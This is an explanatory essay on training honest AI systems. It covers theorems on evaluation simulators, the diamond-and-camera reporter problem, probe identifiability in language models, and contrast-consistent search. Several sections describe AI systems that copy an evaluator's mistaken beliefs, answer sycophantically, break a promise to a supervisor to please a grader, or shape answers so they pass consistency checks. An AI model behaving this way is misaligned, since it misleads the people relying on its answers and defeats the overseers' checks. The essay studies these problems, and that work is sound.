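Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, or score. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding. In the code example, T is whether the code is correct, H is the engineer's verdict, and the decision is the model's answer. The score is 1 if the answer matches H and 0 otherwise, so T affects the score only through H.

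A variable is observable for a decision if an arrow runs from it to the decision, and latent otherwise. Developers also have observables and latents, and they can base rewards only on what they observe. Two parties who observe the same data may still differ in what they can infer from it. For example, a drone may stream its laser scans to both a person and its own AI system. Neither observes the shapes of nearby objects directly, but the AI system may infer them well from scans that the person can't interpret.

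The paper defines an agent as a map from every possible distributional shift to a policy, which is a rule for choosing answers. A distributional shift is an intervention that gives some variables new probabilities. The agent is robustly capable if its policy gets the highest possible expected score after every shift. Suppose a system answers questions about the weather from one station's measurements, and developers check its answers against another station. If the first station's wind gauge jams at zero, a robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops reporting "no wind" and infers the wind from the other measurements.

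A training strategy consists of a scoring rule, a procedure for collecting data and an algorithm that uses the data to turn an initial agent into a trained one. The scoring rule can use only variables the developers observe, and the data come from a limited set of training distributions. The strategy succeeds if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, including about variables latent for the developers. The definitions also cover systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI.

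### When honest and truthful answers coincide

The paper uses one diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's own model of it. An answer's truthfulness depends on the first diagram, and its honesty depends on the second. An agent counts as truthful only if all its answers are truthful after every shift, and the same standard applies to honesty.

An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a faulty model of where the information comes from. The referee who repeats a linesman's rare mistake lacks information. Friedl and colleagues add a second referee, whose model is faulty. His linesmen are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes, so he rules a good goal offside.

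Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both problems. The variable must be "guessable", meaning that whatever the agent observes, one value is almost certainly right. The agent must also be capable enough. The proof relies on a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent must have learned how the variables influence one another if it responds well to every shift. Let δ be the largest loss in expected score, relative to the best policy, that the agent suffers after any shift. The probabilities in its model then differ from the real ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant. If the observations settle the true value, its real probability is 1, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below ½, the true value is the agent's best guess, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

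The guessability condition is demanding. Friedl and colleagues show that it holds exactly when the observations give the true value a probability of 1. A program's text and specification may be enough to determine whether the program is correct, but a temperature reading rarely shows for certain whether the sun was shining. The paper also assumes that agents make the best possible use of their models, whereas a real system may have all the relevant information and still fail to find a bug.

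If developers could reward truth directly, an agent that tried to maximize its reward would state whatever it considered most probable, and so would be honest. But it would have a reason to be honest only while someone rewards true answers. The paper compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, provided that the auctioneer actually hands it over. People who question a deployed model want honest answers even though nobody will check or reward those answers.

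### Two goals that training cannot separate

Lemma 1 is a general result about goals. A training environment is ambiguous between two scoring rules if both have the same best policies under every training distribution. Suppose that under some other distribution, every policy that is best by the second rule does very badly by the first. Suppose also that training with the first rule may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Then it may produce an agent that pursues the second rule under that other distribution. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains competent but at the wrong task.

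Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose one rule rewards the best guess about T and the other rewards agreement with H. If the engineer judges every training snippet correctly, the two rules favour opposite answers only on code whose faults the engineer can't see. Both rules fit all the training data equally well, just as two settings of the simulated coin's μ and σ do when they have the same ratio. So if the evaluator is always right in training but wrong under some other distribution, and training doesn't favour one robustly capable agent over another, training may produce the evaluation simulator.

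The theorem shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the evaluation simulator. The paper defines a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if it may produce either, "for all the developers know". The premise of indifference can therefore hold simply because nobody understands the training algorithm well enough to predict the result.

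The abstract goes further, stating that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, and it does not mention indifference. But two algorithms given identical feedback can still choose differently between two equally successful agents. If a developer could prove that an algorithm always chooses the honest one, Theorem 5.2 would not apply to that algorithm.

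### Mistakes that a model can learn

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

Suppose that the engineer labels 1,000 snippets, of which 50 use a risky way of sharing memory between processes. Forty of the 50 contain a fault, but the engineer notices the fault in only ten of them, and so labels ten snippets "incorrect" and 40 "correct". If the model can't tell these 50 apart, its best guess about each one is that the code is faulty but the label is "correct". The model therefore scores higher by giving the answer it considers false, which matches 40 of the labels instead of ten.

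Suppose instead that the engineer makes the same number of mistakes, 30 in 1,000, by pressing the wrong key at random. The correct label is still the most probable one for any snippet, so the model earns the highest expected score by being honest, whereas the first kind of mistake rewarded dishonesty.

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The proof establishes this for training questions where the two best guesses differ. It doesn't establish how a model will answer new kinds of questions, because a model that copied the engineer on the 50 risky snippets and reported the truth about all other code would score just as well in training.

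Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also inherit two conditions from Richens and Everitt that Theorem 5.2 does not need: no single policy is best under every distribution, and the agent's decision affects only its score. The second condition fails for a chatbot whose users act on its answers, although later work has partly extended the underlying theorem to such cases.

### The arithmetic of anchors

Anchors, cases with a known answer, can break the tie if they include items on which T and H differ. If the two differ on a share d of items, the chance that n randomly chosen items include at least one separating item is

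1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

For d = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of items on which T and H differ | Chance that 300 items include a separating one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

When d is 1%, 300 items include three separating items on average. If the labels are correct, the direct translator matches all 300 and the human simulator matches 297. If people supply the labels, the labels are the values of H, so the same three items favour the human simulator. Collecting more human labels then strengthens the evidence for the wrong reporter.

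Checking the labels helps only if it corrects more than half of the labels on separating items. Suppose 30 of 3,000 items are separating, and a careful review corrects the labels on 20 of them. The direct translator then fails to match 10 labels, and a simulator of the original labellers fails to match 20. But a reporter that simulates the reviewers matches every label.

AI assistants could help reviewers understand more of the hard cases, but perhaps not all of them. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one that can also explain it to people. For example, a future network might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the compute needed for one that could explain why. With limited compute, even assisted reviewers would then be unable to understand some of what the predictor has learned, and a simulator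 of those reviewers would fit every anchor they could label.

Three separating items may also be too few, since a large network can memorize three exceptions. Anchors provide evidence only about the kinds of disagreement they contain. If every separating snippet has a memory fault, a model could learn to report the truth about memory faults and the engineer's opinion about everything else.

An appendix by Christiano and colleagues considers how rare labelling errors would have to be. If training favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it should still do so with sufficiently few errors. They suggest that a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, whereas one that needs a billion might require a rate of about one in a billion. To reduce errors, developers could penalize an answer only if a person is confident that another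 answer is better, and train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They could also look for the few labels that most influence the reporter, then recheck or discard them. However, discarding doubtful items is likely to remove the ones that separate T from H, which leaves the developers in the situation of Theorem 5.2.

### Whether training is indifferent

Real training is unlikely to produce the two reporters equally often. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews evidence that neural networks tend to fit simpler functions first. If a pretrained model already represents truth well, reporting it may be the simplest way to fit the labels, even if some labels are wrong. In a 2023 study of "weak-to-strong generalization", strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of the weaker model's mistakes. Mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing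 with the user, are harder to avoid because a model can reduce its loss substantially by learning the rule.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model how reliable each evaluator is. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters judged users' answers to one-digit additions, and its reward for endorsing a wrong answer depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. After training, the model was given a description it had never seen, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. It then endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the description. But the model learned to follow the description in only six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the reward rule alone did not determine what the model learned.

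Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, may teach the model to follow its evaluator's preferences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

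The copy of a late version that had read that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, while the other copy broke it 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on code style over those of users or developers. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, the models' tendency to side with one of them changed comparatively little during training.

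This is worrying evidence against indifference, but it concerns what a model does when a grader's wishes conflict with someone else's. It doesn't show that the model would repeat a grader's false belief about whether code is correct. The trend also varied between tasks, and the o3 versions had none of the safety training that a released model receives.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that attention to the grader spreads because it earns high scores in many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, and enough variety can make up for its low starting probability.

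The starting model matters too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. In a simulation, a trait that the reward function ignored became more common when it was positively correlated with reward and less common when it was negatively correlated. The trait couldn't change if none of the available actions showed it. This suggests that a perfect evaluator favours neither of the two reporters, while learnable mistakes favour the evaluation simulator if the model already simulates its evaluator some of the time.

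Researchers have only recently begun to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a quantitative framework for them and notes that most discussion of them still relies on qualitative arguments.

### Penalties that might favour the direct translator

Developers could also try to favor an honest model by adding a penalty that is larger for the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues examined several such penalties, called regularizers, and looked for a counterexample to each.

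They objected to penalizing complexity because, as the predictor grows, translation may become more complicated than simulating a person. They illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In their example, people live in this world and recognize objects but not cells. The direct translator has to specify every cell in each object's pattern, while the human simulator needs only people's rules for how the objects behave. As the objects get larger, the list of cells may grow faster than the rules.

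A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole chain of inference, whereas the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the training questions require only easy human inferences, simulating them takes a fixed amount of computation, and looking up the answer in a predictor with ten trillion nodes may take more. Harder questions help only if the direct translator can answer them. Neither reporter could answer a question that required decrypting a message, for example. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

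Developers might instead penalize a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The predictor may determine that a thief takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the direct translator could answer earlier than the human simulator. This penalty can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter could say "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are certain to think it is. It would answer before the direct translator, and would be wrong if the thief then took the diamond.

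Training could also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a human simulator needs only the actions and the footage. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing a description of the intended predictor and answering nonsense when attached to any other. It has little to memorize if the predictor is simple to describe, as a huge simulation based on a few physical laws would be.

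Checking answers for consistency across many cases uses a subtler clue. Suppose that a harmless-looking action helps a thief to tamper with the camera. When the action occurs, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, while people give each 1%. If the footage then shows the diamond, people infer that one of the two happened, but almost certainly not both. Over many such cases, a human simulator would report tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defence equally often, and both together less than 1% of the time. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers would not show this pattern.

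A human simulator could learn to adjust its answers so that they pass such a check. It would need to know where people's predictions go wrong, but it might learn this from a model slightly better than people's, using a tiny fraction of the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample "very far from watertight". They were no longer sure that the problem was fundamentally difficult, rather than difficult in many technical ways, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. That possibility is compatible with the later impossibility theorem, because a penalty that reliably favoured the direct translator would remove the indifference that the theorem assumes.

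### What the theorems leave out

Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the values of variables and exclude others, such as questions about what causes what. Their scoring rule also assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. They offer no solution to the problem.

Theorems 4.1 and 5.2 also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that developers and agent agree on which variable each question refers to. This excludes what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, where a system divides up the world differently from the people who question it. These assumptions make Theorem 5.2 more striking, because honesty isn't guaranteed even when developers and agent share the same concepts. But they limit Theorem 4.1, which doesn't show that honest answers are true when the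 concepts differ.

Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and a system that predicts illness from viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and someone asks whether there was miasma, the researchers think the system should say yes, because something real at the party produced the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say no. But the people's theory is too vague to settle every case, and the system's model may contain no variable that corresponds to "miasma". The formal definition of honesty then gives no answer, because it requires a variable that the system assigns probabilities to.

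## What training on text settles inside a language model

Before developers reward a language model for its answers, they train it to predict text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Two models can make identical predictions with different activations, just as two settings of the simulated coin can give the same share of heads. What a model's predictions imply about its internal variables is therefore a question of identifiability.

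### Equal predictions and linear maps

In the last step of its computation, a model scores each token by combining two lists of numbers. The context vector f(x) is the list of activations in the last layer after the model has read the text x. The token vector g(y) is a fixed list for the token y. The score is their inner product, f(x) · g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The probability of the token is

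P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up exp(f(x) · g(y)) over all tokens, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the context vector is (2, 1) and the token vectors for "yes" and "no" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, and "yes" is e^(2−1), or about 2.7, times as probable as "no".

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved how closely two such models must resemble each other if their predictions are identical. Let the second model have vectors f′ and g′. For any two tokens A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. Z(x) cancels in this ratio, and taking logarithms gives

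(g(A) − g(B)) · f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B)) · f′(x)

Each pair of tokens supplies one equation about the context vectors. If these have n entries, take n pairs and write the differences between token vectors as the rows of two matrices, D and D′:

D f(x) = D′ f′(x)

If D has an inverse, then f(x) = D⁻¹D′ f′(x). The matrix D⁻¹D′ does not depend on x, so a single linear map converts one model's context vectors into the other's for every text.

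The proof's diversity condition requires some n pairs of tokens to have linearly independent difference vectors in both models, which takes at least n + 1 tokens. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand entries per vector. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly chosen token vectors violate the condition with probability zero.

So if a weighted sum of one model's last-layer activations equals the truth variable T, some weighted sum of the other model's activations equals T as well. A linear probe for T can be equally accurate in both.

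### Readable but not at right angles

Suppose a model's context vector is (a, b), where a is high for true claims and b is high for popular ones. A readout with weights (1, 0) gives a, and one with weights (0, 1) gives b. The two weight vectors are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.

Now build a second model by replacing (a, b) with (a + b, b), a change that geometers call a shear. To keep the predictions the same, replace each token vector (p, q) with (p, q − p). Every score is unchanged:

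(a + b)p + b(q − p) = ap + bq

In the second model, a is the first entry minus the second, so its readout has weights (1, −1). The readout for b still has weights (0, 1). The cosine between the two readouts is −1/√2, or about −0.71. If the first entry were a + 10b instead of a + b, the cosine would be about −0.995.

Both readouts are as accurate as before. The predictions therefore determine whether a linear readout for truth exists, but not whether it is at right angles to the one for popularity. A researcher who finds the two readouts at right angles in one model has learned about that model's coordinates. Similarly, a cosine of −0.71 would not show that a model confuses truth with popularity.

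The shear also affects attempts to edit a model's internal state. In the first model, adding the popularity readout's weights (0, 1) to the context vector raises b by 1 and leaves a unchanged. In the second, the same addition raises b by 1 but also lowers a by 1, so the claim counts as more popular and less true, even though those weights measure popularity perfectly.

Any other weighted sum of a and b, such as the earlier blended score (a + b)/√2, can be read from both models just as well, and the theorem does not identify which readout is the one for truth.

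### Directions that predictions ignore

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped the diversity condition. If the context vector has a third entry c, but the third entry of every token vector is zero, then c has no effect on any score. Two models could therefore make identical predictions even if c is 1 for true claims in one model and 1 for sentences with an even number of letters in the other.

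Their theorem separates the parts of the vectors that affect the scores from the rest. Two models make the same predictions if and only if the parts that affect the scores are related by an invertible linear map. The other parts can differ in any way, even nonlinearly, and the two models' vectors can have different lengths. If a probe finds T only in a direction that doesn't affect the scores, other models that predict equally well may lack it.

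Marconato and colleagues also consider adding a question to a text, such as "Is this statement true?" In some models, a linear readout of the context vector for the text alone gives the probabilities that the model would assign to "yes" and "no" after the question. The paper proves that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, provided that the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores.

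Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations for a statement alone can predict its answer when asked if the statement is true. They trained readouts on the activations for 9,123 true and false statements to reproduce the model's "yes" and "no" probabilities. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the readouts matched the models' answers with F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of about 0.9 or higher, compared with about 0.5 for readouts trained on shuffled activations.

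These readouts predict the model's answers, which may be false. When asked to separate opinions from factual statements, Llama did no better than if it had always given the most common answer, yet a readout recovered its answers with an F1 score of 0.88. A model that had learned only the human-answer variable H could pass the truth test in the same way.

Exact equality of predictions is also an idealization. Marconato and colleagues point out that vectors of fixed length may be unable to represent the true distribution of text. The formula gives every sequence a nonzero probability, including sequences that never occur in real text.

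### When predictions are only close

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's. It is the average extra loss, in logarithmic units called nats, from using the second model to predict data that the first model generates. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to converting one model's context vectors into the other's.

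One construction arranges a model's token vectors, all of equal length, around a centre and places each context vector near the token it predicts. A second model shuffles the tokens within this arrangement, and its context vectors move with them. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models almost certain of the same answers, so the divergence between their predictions shrinks, but the clusters of context vectors still have different neighbours. In one numerical version, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map can convert one model's vectors into the other's, never rose above 0.001.

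The researchers found something similar in two image classifiers they trained on the same data. One placed its cluster of trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed it between automobiles and horses. The models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, their predictions were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks produced more similar vectors, so large models may have less of this problem than the theorem allows.

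In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) found a measure of closeness between models that does guarantee similar vectors. This measure, the logit distance, is the root-mean-square difference between two models' scores after subtracting each model's average score. Unlike the KL divergence, it weights improbable tokens as much as probable ones. A small logit distance between two models guarantees a high canonical correlation between their vectors and limits how much a readout can lose when moved from one model to the other.

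A small KL divergence between two models guarantees that their logits are close only if no token is too improbable. If every token has a probability of at least τ in both models, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The bound on the squared distance can fall below 1 only if the divergence is below about 0.00000004.

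The researchers also trained image models, called students, to imitate a teacher model that had learned to recognize 33 classes of birds and 33 attributes such as crest colour. Students that minimized the KL divergence matched the teacher on the classes, but linear readouts recovered the attributes with accuracy barely above the 3% expected by chance. Students trained to match the teacher's scores were somewhat worse at the classes but kept much more of the attribute information. In one version, the readouts' accuracy on the attributes was 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

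A truth variable could be lost in the same way if it rarely affects predictions. If knowing T as well as H helps in only one context in 10,000, and lowers the loss there by half a nat, then leaving out T raises the average loss by 0.00005 nats per token. A model could therefore have an excellent overall loss and still lack a variable that matters only when people are wrong.

### Earlier layers

Researchers usually look for truth in the middle of a network, where these theorems don't directly apply. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* extends the theory to such layers. Suppose training always leads to the same output function, and the part of the network after the chosen layer changes distances between nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then, apart from a rotation, reflection or shift, two trained models' activations in that layer differ by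 at most a constant times √(2L + L²), which is small when L is small.

Unlike rotations, reflections and shifts, a shear doesn't preserve angles. But if L is small enough, a shear could not account for a large difference between two models in the angle between their truth and popularity readouts. The bound grows quickly, however, with the square root rising from 0.14 when L is 0.01 to 0.46 when L is 0.1. According to the paper, L is difficult to measure in practice, although some common training techniques tend to keep it small.

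Independent component analysis (ICA) can then resolve most of the remaining rotational ambiguity, leaving only the order and signs of the components undetermined. But if truth influences opinion, ICA may recover truth and the popular error e instead of truth and opinion.

The paper distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same result, up to a stated change. It is structurally identifiable if that result also matches a hidden variable that produced the data. Ten training runs that all produced the same representation of H would demonstrate statistical identifiability for H, but they would not reveal T. The paper's theorem on structural identifiability needs further assumptions about how the data arose, and covers models that perfectly reconstruct their inputs. In one test on microscope images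 of cells, ICA helped separate biological differences from differences between laboratory batches.

### Concepts behind the text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make assumptions about how text arises and ask whether next-token prediction recovers its hidden causes. In their model, discrete latent concepts produce both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may influence one another in any way. Let cᵢ be one possible combination of their values. The theorem states that

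f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b

The context vector is thus approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of all the combinations, given the text. T and H have four combinations, from "true and believed" to "false and disbelieved". The result could explain why linear probes work and why activations often differ in a consistent direction between texts that differ in one concept. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem in simulations and in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families.

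The approximation depends on several conditions besides perfect prediction and diverse token vectors. The context and next token together must almost determine the latent concepts. Considered without the context, the tokens used in the proof must imply nearly the same thing about the concepts. For a given context, switching between those tokens must not greatly change the log-probability of any combination of concepts.

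In the earlier example, people are right 80% of the time and the data contain only their reports. The first condition fails there because even unlimited reports leave a 20% chance of error about T. Text that includes measurements could meet the condition, but the theorem doesn't establish how much such text a model would need.

Even when the conditions hold, the matrix A may blend the combinations. Twenty yes/no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, but a context vector in Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 entries. Some differences between combinations must therefore disappear, and the theorem does not guarantee that the difference between truth and opinion survives.

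### How training could create a truth variable

Training on text favors representing truth if doing so helps a model predict that text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that it does help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. If a web page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can give a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

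The evidence comes from about 71,000 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles, where annotators had marked 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread at random. This support is indirect because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, an article that correctly denies two rumours would have two events marked false, even though its statements are true.

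For their main experiment, the researchers generated sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of sequences, both attributes were correct. In the rest, both were random. Someone who sees a wrong first attribute can infer that the second will be random too. With very many possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the average loss on the second attribute by up to

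−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

which is 1 bit when half the sequences are correct but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A small network with one layer of attention, the operation that combines information from different positions, can detect a wrong attribute by cancellation. In a simplified version, the subject adds its expected attribute and subtracts itself, while the attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. These four terms cancel if the attribute is correct; otherwise they remain and, with weights of 1, form a vector of length 2.

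The network then rescales its activations to a fixed length. After a correct attribute, the other components of the activations are smaller, so rescaling strengthens the prediction for the second subject. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this network, true and false sequences are linearly separable at the first attribute with rescaling but not without it.

They trained a fuller version, whose attention and token vectors were also learned, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ at 0.99. The network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of data, but a linear truth readout appeared only after about 7,500, and fairly suddenly. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second attribute after a wrong first one. The readout appeared later when ρ was 0.999 and never when ρ was 1. Removing every false statement from such a dataset would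 therefore also remove what leads the network to learn this variable.

Small networks trained on natural-language facts, one type of fact at a time, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, the correct completion was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the researchers shifted one layer's activations by a multiple of the average difference between its activations for true and false statements, the correct completion tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The experiment connects the readout with the model's behaviour but doesn't show that Llama uses the cancellation mechanism, which the researchers describe as one of several possible routes.

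In this study, a "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in training. If the small network had been trained on biology texts from 1950, it would have memorized 48 as the number of human chromosomes and treated 46 as an error. It would have learned something much closer to H than to T.

### Errors that fit together

In the main experiment of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so that neither had the advantage of being more frequent. In one dataset the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed a single false rule.

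Comparing the correct solution with a single error can overstate a model's preference for the truth in such an experiment. Suppose the error can take ten forms, and a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single error, but the model has only learned that half the solutions are wrong. Krestnikov therefore divides the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of the correct solution and all possible errors. A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training data scores 50% on this measure.

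With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. It ranked the correct solution above the single error in its training data for 87.4% of problems, which would have suggested a much stronger preference. Smaller models scored below 50% on the main dataset, partly because they gave some probability to answers that never occurred. On a second dataset, models with 12 million or more parameters showed a preference for correct solutions.

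When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, the correct solutions had no advantage at any model size. Models preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and in closer to 50% when both solutions had the same length. Their preference then depended on how often each rule appeared in training. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. Training also didn't filter out a consistent substitution in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as changing every "France" to "Japan".

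The paper's first version argued that models prefer truth because a true system is more compressible, meaning it takes less information to describe than a collection of errors. The title still reflects this idea, but the revised version no longer treats it as established. One argument relied on a jump in pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. The corrected measure barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov withdrew that argument, along with the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that coherent errors push it below chance.

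A later experiment points to predictability instead. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters were shown correct products alongside wrong ones. When the models could not predict which wrong answer would appear, the correct answer's share was about 55% to 57%. When the last digit of one number determined the size of the error, the share fell to 43% to 45%. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the rule selected. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false system or become less sure of the arithmetic.

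The 86-million-parameter model favored the correct answer over one consistent false rule, 55.6% to 44.4%. That rule changed only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements, so it remains unclear which coherent errors survive. All these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the clearest results concern generated mathematics.

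### True, reliable or coherent

A variable that helps a model predict text might represent whether a claim is true, whether its source is reliable, or whether the claim fits the system of beliefs found in most texts. These usually agree, but not always:

| Claim and source | True | From a generally reliable source | Fits most texts of its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France", on a quiz site full of errors | Yes | No | Yes |
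| "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", in a 1950 textbook | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Human cells have 46 chromosomes", in Tjio and Levan's 1956 paper | Yes | Yes | No |

In Ravfogel and colleagues' generated sequences, the two attributes are either both correct or both random, so a variable for truth ("this attribute is right") and one for reliability ("this source gives right attributes") have almost the same values in training. Sequences with one correct and one wrong attribute would distinguish them. Llama is less confident after false sentences, as one would expect of a model that tracks reliability, but a model that merely continued a pattern of wrong answers could behave the same way.

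A variable for an author's reliability could sometimes reveal truths that most people reject. If the few authors who report that humans have 46 chromosomes are also unusually accurate on matters that other texts confirm, a model might learn to associate 46 with reliable sources. This would not work for an error that reliable authors share, as in 1950, when they reported 48.

Krestnikov measured the models' predictions rather than their activations, so the models may well have contained a variable that tracked which system a solution followed. Such a variable would help with prediction, because a text that has used the false rule once will probably use it again. But when the two systems are equally common and equally predictable, prediction alone gives no reason to label one of them "true". The proposal for a Scientist AI assumes that factual variables will dominate as explanations of text,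 and Krestnikov's results do not support that assumption in this case.

Measurements could help distinguish the correct chromosome count from an equally coherent wrong one. If texts using either count also had to predict what appears in thousands of microscope images, the wrong count would need a separate explanation for each image that contradicted it. The errors would then be harder to predict than the truth, which is the condition under which Krestnikov's larger models favoured the correct answer. This advantage would disappear if people altered the images to match the count they expected, because the altered records would be as coherent as accurate ones.

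## Searching a model's activations for truth

Training on text may leave a truth variable somewhere in a model's activations, but researchers still have to find it. A probe fitted to human labels may find H instead of T. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces a method that searches without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

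### Contrast-consistent search

To use CCS, a researcher starts with a list of yes/no questions and writes each one with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token of each.

The two texts end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts this average from each text's activations. It does the same separately for the "No" texts.

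The researcher then trains a probe that turns the adjusted activations into a number between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. The loss for each question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first pair, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

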